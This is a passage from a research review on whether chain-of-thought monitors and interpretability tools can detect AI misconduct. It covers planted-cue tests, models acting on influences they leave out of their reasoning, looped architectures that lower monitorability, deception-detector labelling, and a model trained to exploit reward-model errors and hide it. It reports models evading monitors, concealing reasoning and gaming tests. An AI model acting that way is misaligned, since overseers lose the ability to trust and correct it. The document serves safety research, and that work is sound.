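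So an associational readout can support a prediction about behaviour even when the causal story it suggests is false. An observer can use the heads to predict which rule a model will follow, just as a doctor can diagnose a disease from a symptom that does not cause it. But anyone who wants to repair the model by removing the heads needs the causal evidence, because without it they could make things worse.

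The study also shows the risk of testing causes only on familiar inputs. Erasing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar data by an average of only 0.6%, but had large effects on the new sequences. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A developer who disables a component and sees no change on ordinary prompts may therefore be wrong to conclude that the component is also unnecessary on unusual ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere.

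Their success at prediction depended on hundreds of comparable models, two known candidate rules, and test data that showed which rule each model had learned. CHIVE's predictors had no such set of models to learn from when they tried to interpret the tools' outputs. A developer with a single frontier model is in a similar position. To learn which internal patterns go with bad behaviour in a new setting, the developer would need other models whose behaviour in that setting is already known.

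## Written reasoning as evidence of what drove an answer

Developers of frontier models already monitor their models' chains of thought for misbehaviour. This written reasoning can support two different claims. One is faithfulness, which means that the reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. The other is monitorability, which means that a monitor reading it can predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether a hint changed the answer.

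*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives separate tests for faithfulness and monitorability. A step of reasoning is faithful if the model's activations encode the step's content and this encoding helps to cause the output. A behaviour is monitorable by a given kind of monitor if monitors of that kind detect it more accurately than a baseline on new cases. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor's competence as well as on the model.

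A monitor could miss a problem in faithful reasoning or catch one in unfaithful reasoning. For example, a model might faithfully record a long proof that contains a subtle error, and the monitor might not be good enough at mathematics to notice. Another model might copy an answer from a leaked file and invent a justification that supports a different answer. The justification would be unfaithful, but the mismatch could still let a monitor catch the copying.

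### A monitor that failed with the correct answer in front of it

Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, 200 tasks of deciding whether code contained a security flaw. They fed the model's reasoning back into it and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probes detected whether the reasoning contained particular steps, such as identifying a flaw or tracing how data moves through the program, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98.

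These scores are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the reasoning was part of the input and a classifier that read only the text did about as well. The researchers therefore also ran the model on 59 tasks while removing the variation in its activations along the probe's direction for identifying a flaw. This changed 15 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. It also eliminated the step of identifying a flaw in 13 of the 27 cases where that step had appeared. This is only weak evidence that the direction matters to both the reasoning and the verdict, because the p-values are borderline (0.051 and 0.034) and a direction with no special role would beat all five random ones about one time in six.

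The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models that judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. It received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 new tasks, its label matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this baseline on two larger models. Across all three monitored models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Under stricter instructions that required quoted evidence from the code, the jury labelled almost no analysis correct.

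In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. This could not happen, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but a human expert with the same materials rejected it. Overall, two human annotators agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The jury's kappa with each annotator was about 0.15.

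The jury had to compare an analysis with the code and the reference answer, and whether the reasoning matched the model's computation made no difference to that task. The jury's failure is therefore not evidence about faithfulness. A developer who blamed unfaithful reasoning might train models to write more reasoning when the weak part was the monitor. But the evidence for faithfulness is so limited that the case doesn't show a monitor failing on a fully faithful trace, and a stronger monitor might have succeeded.

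### A monitor that succeeded without needing the reasoning

For the opposite case, Li and colleagues used 398 multiple-choice questions and added a false cue to the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor endorsed a particular wrong option. On one history question, DeepSeek-14B correctly answered that Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage. With a cue that the professor endorsed the reconstruction of trade routes, the model chose that instead. Adding the cue switched its answer from the correct option to the endorsed one on 48 questions.

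GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced test of switched and unswitched answers, but it also received the correct answers. Every switched case ended in the endorsed option and every other case ended in the correct one, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22. The result gives no evidence that the reasoning helped the monitor or that the reasoning was faithful.

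About 73% of the traces mentioned the professor, but a mention doesn't show how that cue affected the answer. Seven patching tests failed to find a compact part of the model that controlled the effect. The effect may be spread across the model, or the methods may have been too weak to locate it.

Li and colleagues respond to such gaps by proposing that researchers attach a licensing statement to each result. The statement names the property claimed and the material examined, which could be activations, raw reasoning, a summary of it or an explanation written for users. It then lists the links between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and marks each one as supported, unsupported or merely assumed. A conclusion is licensed only if the evidence supports every link it needs. They apply this to an imagined university that wants to use DeepSeek-14B as a tutor:

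| Link | Status | Conclusion the university might draw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From computation to reasoning | Tested, unsupported | The reasoning shows students how the model reached its answer | Not licensed |
| From reasoning to answer | Assumed | The answer is based on the stated reasoning | Conditionally licensed |
| From reasoning and answer to the monitor's verdict | Tested, supported | The monitor can flag swayed answers in similar cases | Licensed |

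Even the licensed conclusion applies only to similar cases where the monitor has the correct answer, and a university with the correct answers could find the swayed cases without reading any reasoning. With only 22 cases, a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%. Licensing statements would be more useful if they always included the score of a monitor given everything except the reasoning, much as CHIVE compared its tools with the transcript alone.

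### The planted-cue test

Most studies of written reasoning plant a cue whose effect they can measure. X is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Y is 1 if the model gives the answer that the cue favours. Z is 1 if the monitor reports, after reading the reasoning, that the cue influenced the answer. Researchers run the model many times with and without the cue, then calculate three quantities:

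- Total effect: TE = P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)
- Minimum share due to the cue: R = TE / P(Y=1 | X=1)
- Monitorability score: P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R, with any value above 1 counted as 1

Epidemiologists call R the "excess fraction" and use it to estimate how many cases of a disease an exposure must account for. Guan and colleagues adapted it for monitors.

Suppose a model is asked the same question 200 times, half of them with a hint. It gives the hinted answer in 30 of the 100 runs without the hint and 80 of the 100 runs with it. The total effect is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and R is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the model doesn't reach that answer more often by other routes when the hint is present, the hint must account for at least 50 of the 80 answers.

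We can't tell from the counts which 50 transcripts the hint influenced. Any one of the 80 might be among the 30 or so in which the model would have given that answer anyway. The hint may also have influenced more than 50, because the model might rely on it in all 80 runs and reach the same answer from other evidence in 30 of the runs where the hint is missing. The chance that the hint influenced a randomly chosen transcript from the 80 is therefore between 62.5% and 100%.

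Suppose the monitor reports the hint's influence in 20 of the 80 transcripts, or 25%. The monitorability score is then 0.25/0.625, or 0.4. Even if all 20 reports are right, the hint influenced at least 30 of the other 60 answers. So when the monitor reports no influence in this setting, there is still at least an even chance that the hint influenced the answer.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* why a researcher can't label a single transcript by removing the hint and rerunning the model. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the answer can change by chance, and two runs with identical reasoning could receive opposite labels. Fixing the random seed or always taking the most probable token doesn't solve the problem, because any change to the prompt slightly alters the probabilities, and the runs with and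 without the hint can diverge even if the hint is irrelevant.

The score also doesn't count false alarms. A monitor that flagged the cue every time would get a perfect score, although its reports would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Guan and colleagues also report how often a monitor correctly leaves the cue unflagged. Bürger and colleagues argue that the planted-cue test usually can't identify the cases where the cue should go unflagged, and they checked their monitor against human labels instead.

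### Influences that nobody told the model to hide

Many tests of monitors instruct the model to do something covert and check whether its reasoning reveals this. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, suspected that these tests are too easy. They compared two ways of presenting the same irrelevant detail, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. The implicit version mentions the detail in passing, while in the explicit version the user tells the model to act on it and to conceal having done so.

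They tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on four kinds of task. The models made everyday choices between two options, rated work such as essays and job applications, answered hard exam questions, and wrote code with a software library of their choice. In the exam task, the implicit cue was a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier examples. They gave the reasoning to a monitor based on GPT-5 and told it exactly which detail to look for. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence when the model's behaviour had changed.

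| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with a system prompt about staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Exam questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choice of library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

Telling models to conceal the influence often made it easier to detect, because they tended to discuss the instruction in their reasoning. In the explicit versions, extra pressure to avoid the monitor lowered detection from 62% to 52% for everyday choices and from 68% to 17% for ratings. High detection rates in tests with covert instructions are therefore poor evidence that a monitor will notice an ordinary bias.

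The last column matters more in practice, because developers might well tell a model to base its analysis on price, timing and convenience instead of background details. In the everyday choices, this instruction barely reduced how often the detail changed the model's choice, but it cut detection from 16% to 5%. The models mostly stopped mentioning the detail but still acted on it, so anyone who checked the chain of thought would have wrongly concluded that the instruction had worked.

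Some of the undetected changes may have been random. Duzan and Cooper Stickland screened for tasks on which the models' answers were stable, but the detection rate still counts every changed choice as a real case of influence, so random changes would make the monitor look worse than it is. They are less likely to explain the gap between the two versions, since both use the same tasks and details. The monitor also had only a summary of the Claude models' reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't release the full text. The monitor agreed with human readers on 88% of 120 cases, so its misreadings probably explain only part of the gap.

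### The argument that necessary reasoning must be visible

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when models left a cue out of their reasoning, it was because they hadn't needed to reason in writing. The models could work out the answer internally and then write a justification for it. When a task is too hard for that, the written reasoning is part of the computation, and a monitor can read it.

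A standard language model passes information through its layers only once per token, so a result computed in the last layer can return to the first only as part of the text. The model therefore has to use written reasoning for any task that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow. If serious misconduct takes that much planning, the model has to plan it in the text, where a monitor can find it.

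This seems right about difficult tasks, but it doesn't follow that misconduct during a difficult task also needs written reasoning. A coding agent may need pages of reasoning to understand a problem, and none to decide to hard-code the results that the tests expect. Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity to separate these cases:

- Level 0: the model may not need written reasoning to reach the answer.
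- Level 1: it needs written reasoning to reach the answer, but the influence that the monitor is looking for could enter separately.
- Level 2: that influence can't be separated from the necessary reasoning, though it may only tilt many steps slightly.
- Level 3: handling the influence itself takes a long run of consecutive steps devoted mainly to it.

They tested the lower levels on tasks where reasoning greatly improves accuracy, such as diagnosing thyroid conditions from patient records. For each patient and each entry in the record, they sampled up to 2,000 responses with the entry and 2,000 without it. They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Another language model then judged whether each chain of thought used the entry.

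The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses that required reasoning, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor in the diagnosis, so both had monitorability scores close to zero. The model could not have reached these diagnoses first and invented a justification afterwards, so the explanation from Emmons and colleagues doesn't apply to them.

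Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the two entries could have influenced the answer after the reasoning was written. They took reasoning that the model had written without seeing the patient's sex, added the sex to the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed, and made the model answer at the point where it had settled on a diagnosis. Adding the sex this way had only about 7% of the entry's full effect, and the figure for the thyroxine entry was 14%. Most of the influence therefore seems to come through the written reasoning, even though the text doesn't mention it. The test isn't conclusive, since reasoning that already favours one diagnosis could hide a separate effect.

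This may be harmless. Normal ranges for some blood tests could differ between men and women, and a model might apply the right range without saying so, as a doctor might. But if a model used the patient's sex improperly without saying so, a monitor looking for that would miss it too.

The argument is most defensible when limited to Level 3. To sabotage a project without being caught, a model may have to work out what its overseers can see, find a weak point and devise an innocent explanation. Those steps are about the misconduct, so they can't all be small biases in reasoning about something else. Emmons and colleagues found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability in experiments that Bürger and colleagues think very likely reached this level. Bürger and colleagues expect the same result wherever misconduct takes enough consecutive steps, unless training pressure, a model's control over its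 own text or unreadable reasoning prevents it.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested something close to this. They replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. For example, one company operates the airline, another handles its luggage, and the luggage company was fined for withholding pay. The models could connect the airline with the fine only by reasoning in writing. In the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 6% to 76%.

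This is good evidence that necessity helps, but the monitor still missed about half of the changed choices. One possible reason is that a model has to write out the chain to find the fine, but can leave out that the fine decided its choice.

How much a model has to write also depends on the model. Most of the models needed written reasoning for chains of 6 links, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 the chains had to be 15 links long. If this trend continues, later models may not write out plans that today's models would.

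A looped model passes information through the same layers several times before writing each token, so it can do more computation between tokens. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops in Ouro, a family of small open models, while telling the models to conceal a cue. Raising the number from four to eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter version lowered its monitorability score from 78% to 42% on logic questions and from 41% to 24% on science questions. However, scores on five of the eight tasks stayed roughly stable, and looped models were not clearly less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. A looped design is therefore a reason to retest a model, but it does not on its own show that a monitor will fail.

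The last premise is that a monitor can understand whatever the model has to write. Bürger and colleagues note that even at Level 3, a model may need the extra tokens for its computation without needing them to describe that computation. Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. So the argument gives a reason to expect monitors to do better when misconduct needs long planning, but it doesn't guarantee detection. It offers little reassurance about misconduct that needs only a slight bias in judgement.

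### Whether activations keep what the text leaves out

If a model omits a cue from its reasoning, its activations may still reveal that it used the cue. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares text monitors with activation probes on versions of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Some prompts included the correct answer as the user's guess, and the monitors had to identify when this hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers first trained the model to rely on such hints to varying degrees, because some versions didn't do so naturally.

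The table gives approximate AUROCs for the version that writes out its reasoning, averaged over several stages of that training. The new datasets contain the same kind of question from a different source.

| Monitor | Maths | Maths, new dataset | General questions | General questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only whether the answer matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
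| Language model prompted to judge the text | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Language model trained to classify the text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Probe on the answer's activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The text monitors did as well as the probe in maths because the model often calculated one number and then gave the hinted one as its answer. The answer contradicted the last step of the reasoning in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and 4% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 20. For general questions, the figures were 26% and 7%, a ratio of under 4, because a model can easily write plausible support for almost any option. When Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the trained text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

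So the text monitors succeeded in maths largely because the reasoning did not explain the answer, which made it monitorable without being faithful. Such a monitor could fail if a model adjusted its calculation to reach the hinted number, because the reasoning would then match the answer even though the answer still depended on the hint.

The researchers also tested models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words. A probe on the answer's activations still worked well on these models in maths, so the hint remained detectable without readable text. On the new dataset of general questions, however, the probe's AUROC for one of them fell by 0.25, to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

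The advantage of probes in this study doesn't contradict CHIVE, where tools that read activations added nothing beyond the transcript. Ferreira and colleagues trained their probes on labelled examples of the exact behaviour they were meant to detect, while the tools in CHIVE were general-purpose. A developer looking for a kind of misconduct it has never caught would have no such examples. Ferreira and colleagues also labelled individual cases by whether the answer changed when they removed the hint, a method that Bürger and colleagues reject. Some labels are therefore probably wrong, but this matters less for comparing monitors, because all of them were tested against the same labels.

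### Where GPT-6 Astra stands

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers told the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The tests show what the model can do when told to, not how often it does so in ordinary use. But Duzan and Cooper Stickland's work suggests that detection rates could be lower in tests without instructions to hide anything.

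OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This version of the necessity argument has the same weakness. The thyroid results came from tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, but the monitor missed the influence because the influence itself needed little. The range of tasks that need little written reasoning may also be growing. Wang and colleagues cite work by Neel Nanda in which Astra solved complex reasoning problems without a chain of thought.

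The cause of the decline is uncertain. More capable models may need to write less, or Astra's architecture may contribute. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used a looped design, a claim that Wang and colleagues describe as speculation. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

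Lower monitorability also makes one reassuring result harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer because it misbehaved less or because its reasoning revealed less. Suppose both models misbehaved in 2% of tasks, and the monitor caught 60% of Sol's cases but only 30% of Astra's. It would flag 1.2% of Sol's tasks and 0.6% of Astra's, even though both misbehaved equally often. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need the monitor's true-positive rate for each model, measured on the same kind of misconduct.

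## Validating a tool when the true answer is unknown

To measure a monitor's true-positive rate, researchers need cases of misconduct that they identified without the monitor. Harmful actions are often easy to identify this way. Anyone can find the macros in the macro case by opening the script, or notice a missing test file by comparing the folder before and after.

Validating a tool that detects a model's beliefs or intentions is circular. To find out how often the tool detects an intention to deceive, researchers need transcripts in which they already know whether the model had that intention. They usually can't tell from the behaviour alone, which is why they wanted the tool. It seems they could check it only with another tool they already trust, and they would have to check that one too.

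### Thermometers and gravity waves

Physicists faced the same circular problem when they tried to measure temperature. A liquid thermometer is accurate only if its liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, but checking that requires knowing the true temperature. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. NYU lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature* reproduce his comparison of readings (in °C) from three thermometers, each filled with a different liquid.

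| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers calibrated them at those two points. They disagree by up to 24 degrees in between, and the readings alone don't show which is right. Deception detectors could have the same problem, agreeing on blatant lies and plain truths while disagreeing about most cases in between.

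One way to avoid the circularity is to let each type of thermometer define its own kind of temperature. Someone could likewise define deception as whatever a certain probe measures, but then the probe's score would no longer be evidence about whether a model is trying to mislead anyone.

Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the nineteenth-century French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with each other even when they were built differently. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test at high temperatures, while air thermometers did much better. Regnault could therefore reject an inconsistent instrument, but a consistent one could still be wrong.

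Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. In The HPS Podcast's summary, people begin from an imperfect position and use the results of their inquiry to correct it. People trusted the first thermometers because the readings roughly matched their own sense of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to find where that sense was misleading. Researchers could similarly train a detector on rough labels, then examine the cases where the detector and the labels disagree. But they would need further evidence about those cases to tell whether the label or the detector was wrong.

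The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar circle, the experimenter's regress. Scientists trust an instrument because it gives good results, and trust the results because they came from a good instrument. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Collins held that calibration can't break this circle, and that scientists escape it through agreement that comes from outside the experiment. His best-known case is the physicist Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Other groups found nothing, but nobody knew whether there were waves strong enough to detect, so their detectors could have been better or worse than Weber's.

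Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that calibration often does break the circle. The abstract of his 1997 paper *Calibration* defines it as "the use of a surrogate signal to standardize an instrument". Weber's critics fed pulses of energy into their detectors and showed that the detectors registered them, but it remained uncertain whether real gravitational waves would resemble the pulses. Franklin considers this case unusual. He thinks the surrogate is clearly adequate in most experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*.

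Researchers can easily make a model say false things on request and check whether a deception detector responds. They don't know whether any current model deceives for its own purposes, or whether a model that did would look the same internally as one that says false things on request.

### Agreement between different instruments

Ian Hacking proposed a way to gain confidence in a result without first testing the instrument on a known case. If two instruments that work on different physical principles show the same pattern, it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to have produced it by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* accepts the argument but points out that sometimes only one kind of instrument is available.

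Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach on an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but Claude Opus 4.6 called a tool that had been rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. In the graphs, a feature for "ends in 91", already active while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

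The agreement between the two methods is good support for the account of where the answer came from, because they are likely to make different mistakes. They aren't fully independent, though, since both use the same model's activations and the researchers had a hypothesis from the NLA before they made the graphs. The NLA's text also mentioned deception at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, because earlier descriptions contained nothing similar. That interpretation is reasonable, but the graphs don't test the model's intentions.

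Agreement between instruments can also be misleading if they share an origin. Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by the shrinkage of clay, and Chang describes how Wedgwood's critics preferred several other methods. According to NYU's notes, Chang argues that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. This agreement is strong evidence only if the methods had no common source of error.

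### Which property a score measures

Psychologists have dealt with unobservable properties for a long time. They call the property that a test is meant to measure, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores really do reflect that property. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply these ideas to machine learning. They write an inference from a score as

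M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of extra assumptions, and I is the conclusion.

The least demanding conclusion to draw from a test score is that the model will do about as well on new examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions sufficient for this: the test data are independent of the model, they are random samples from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of a benchmark's transcripts as honest or deceptive. If these conditions hold, it will match the benchmark's labels on about 95% of new transcripts from the same source. To conclude that the probe detects deception, one must also assume that the labels correctly identify deception.

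Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers define the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For the probe, the last step might narrow "detects deception" to "separates instructed lies from honest answers in prompts like these". On this account, validity belongs to the inference, so the same probe can be valid for the narrow claim and invalid for the broad one. A rival account treats validity as a feature of the instrument, which might be valid, for example, because the property it measures causes its readings. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary.

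Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, adds a requirement much like Regnault's, that measurement be stable. In her definition, measurement is stable if every acceptable version of the training process gives approximately the same reading for the same observation, in every context where the measured property keeps its meaning. Accuracy, calibration and robustness don't guarantee this. For example, two thermometers trained by machine learning could both pass the usual accuracy tests but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, in which case at least one of them isn't reliably measuring temperature.

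Researchers could test an NLA's stability without knowing what the model believes, by training the NLA several times and comparing its descriptions of the same activation. The descriptions may not be stable even within a single training run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked how often an NLA mentioned a known flaw in the target model as training progressed. The mentions generally increased but spiked about halfway through, and the researchers could not explain why. An investigator's findings could therefore depend on when training stopped.

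Reconstruction quality, the only score that an NLA provides without labels, can't replace such checks. Denamganaï's experiment suggested that it does little to separate true claims about the input from false ones, although researchers treat it as a test of whether an explanation is faithful, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal a model's hidden knowledge, tell whether a hint had misled it, and detect when it silently fabricated something. Performance on all three tasks improved early in training, but further training made it worse on some of them. Bazzani and Mossing could discover this only because they had cases with known answers.

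### Why deception is hard to label

The labels used to test deception detectors are themselves in dispute. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal.

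It can be difficult to distinguish strategy from reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by being obviously sceptical and seeing whether the dog keeps whining. A poker player who bluffs would play differently if she thought her opponent could see her cards.

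Many examples from AI research could be either planned or habitual. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it when the final decision favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or training might have given it a habit of writing critically about certain people. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle it. The distinction matters for testing a detector because planned and habitual behaviour may have little in common inside the model.

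Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. One test in the MASK benchmark gives the model the role of a secret service agent who guards classified documents and is the only person who knows about an incident. The President then asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice, then assured him that it was. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the model may have been speaking in character, as an actor does, rather than lying.

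Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real developers. When asked what job the writer of a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that the writer was an AI safety researcher. The questions may have drawn attention to the artificiality, so these answers don't prove that the model regarded the scene as fiction while responding to the prompts.

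A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer, and Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it seldom identified itself as Gemini again. The same request almost always ended the role-play in MASK, and the effect also didn't last when Gemini was told to "pretend" to be Qwen. Gemini may therefore have been sincerely wrong about its identity, in which case a good lie detector should not flag its claim. A benchmark might still label the claim a lie, because Gemini identifies itself correctly in other contexts.

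Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, of which 60 are really role-play and 40 are strategic deception. One detector flags 90% of the role-play and 10% of the strategic deception, or 58 transcripts in total. Another flags all 40 cases of strategic deception and no role-play. The benchmark would rank the first detector higher, although it misses 36 of the 40 cases of strategic deception. Labels don't have to be perfect, since random errors would affect both detectors in much the same way. But here the mislabelled transcripts are all role-play, which a detector might respond to.

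### Five ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and conclude that each is useful but insufficient.

The first is to detect known falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still need to know what the model believes, so the earlier difficulties still apply. For example, a model that learned to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may know that the answers are wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a false line in a story should count as a known falsehood.

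A second approach is to take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to deceive the user, the label is usually clear. But a benchmark built this way counts only the deception that the model wrote down and labels silent deception as honest. A detector that responded only to words about deception would score well. Smith and colleagues considered this approach sound for the models of 2025 but expected later models to deceive without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its reasoning text makes this concern more pressing.

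The third is to train the deception, or the belief behind it, into a model. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so the model may learn to give false answers without intending to deceive. Researchers can also train a model on synthetic documents that present a false fact as true, then treat the model as believing it. But they have to check that the training worked, using the same methods they would use on any other model. Slocum and colleagues found that this training sometimes fails, especially when the fact is implausible. Training the model to hide the belief makes checking harder, because researchers can no longer just ask the model. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model may refuse to reveal what gender it thinks the user is but still adapt its answers to that gender.

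The fourth approach is to study deception where it arises naturally, especially in agents that use tools. An agent's actions can contradict its statements, as when it modifies a test and then reports that the code works. Such cases are worth catching whatever their cause, but they have more possible explanations than the results of a controlled experiment, and many may be reflexes that training rewarded.

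The last approach is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they generalise to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, but they argue that showing it had worked would require confirmed examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would need to show this before delaying a release because of the detector.

The problem of attributing any beliefs to a language model underlies all five. Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps to predict its behaviour. An observer who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can often infer what it believes. This is harder with a language model because its goals are uncertain, its apparent beliefs change with the prompt, and its only actions in an ordinary conversation are further statements, so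 several combinations of beliefs and goals may fit everything it does.

Even correct labels for deception wouldn't guarantee a working detector. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any component that represents them. It finds each one through its general search for good moves. If deception arises in a model in a similar way, it may have no consistent internal sign for a probe to learn.

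For these reasons, a high score on today's benchmarks is weak evidence that existing detectors can detect strategic deception, although they may still work.

### An auditing game with a planted objective

Researchers can avoid part of the circularity by training a model to have a known flaw and testing whether investigators who don't know the flaw can find it. Such a model is called a model organism. The planted flaw serves the same purpose as Franklin's surrogate signal.

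In 2025, Anthropic built a model for this purpose with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about a fictional paper that listed 52 errors supposedly common to all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. This partly answers the concern that such a model learns only reflexes. In the original auditing game, three of four teams of researchers discovered the objective.

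Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI agent as the investigator. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the published game. In different runs, the agent could talk to the model, search its training data, or use an SAE or an NLA. To win, the agent had to go beyond finding the chocolate and establish that the model had knowledge of the reward models' errors as a documented phenomenon.

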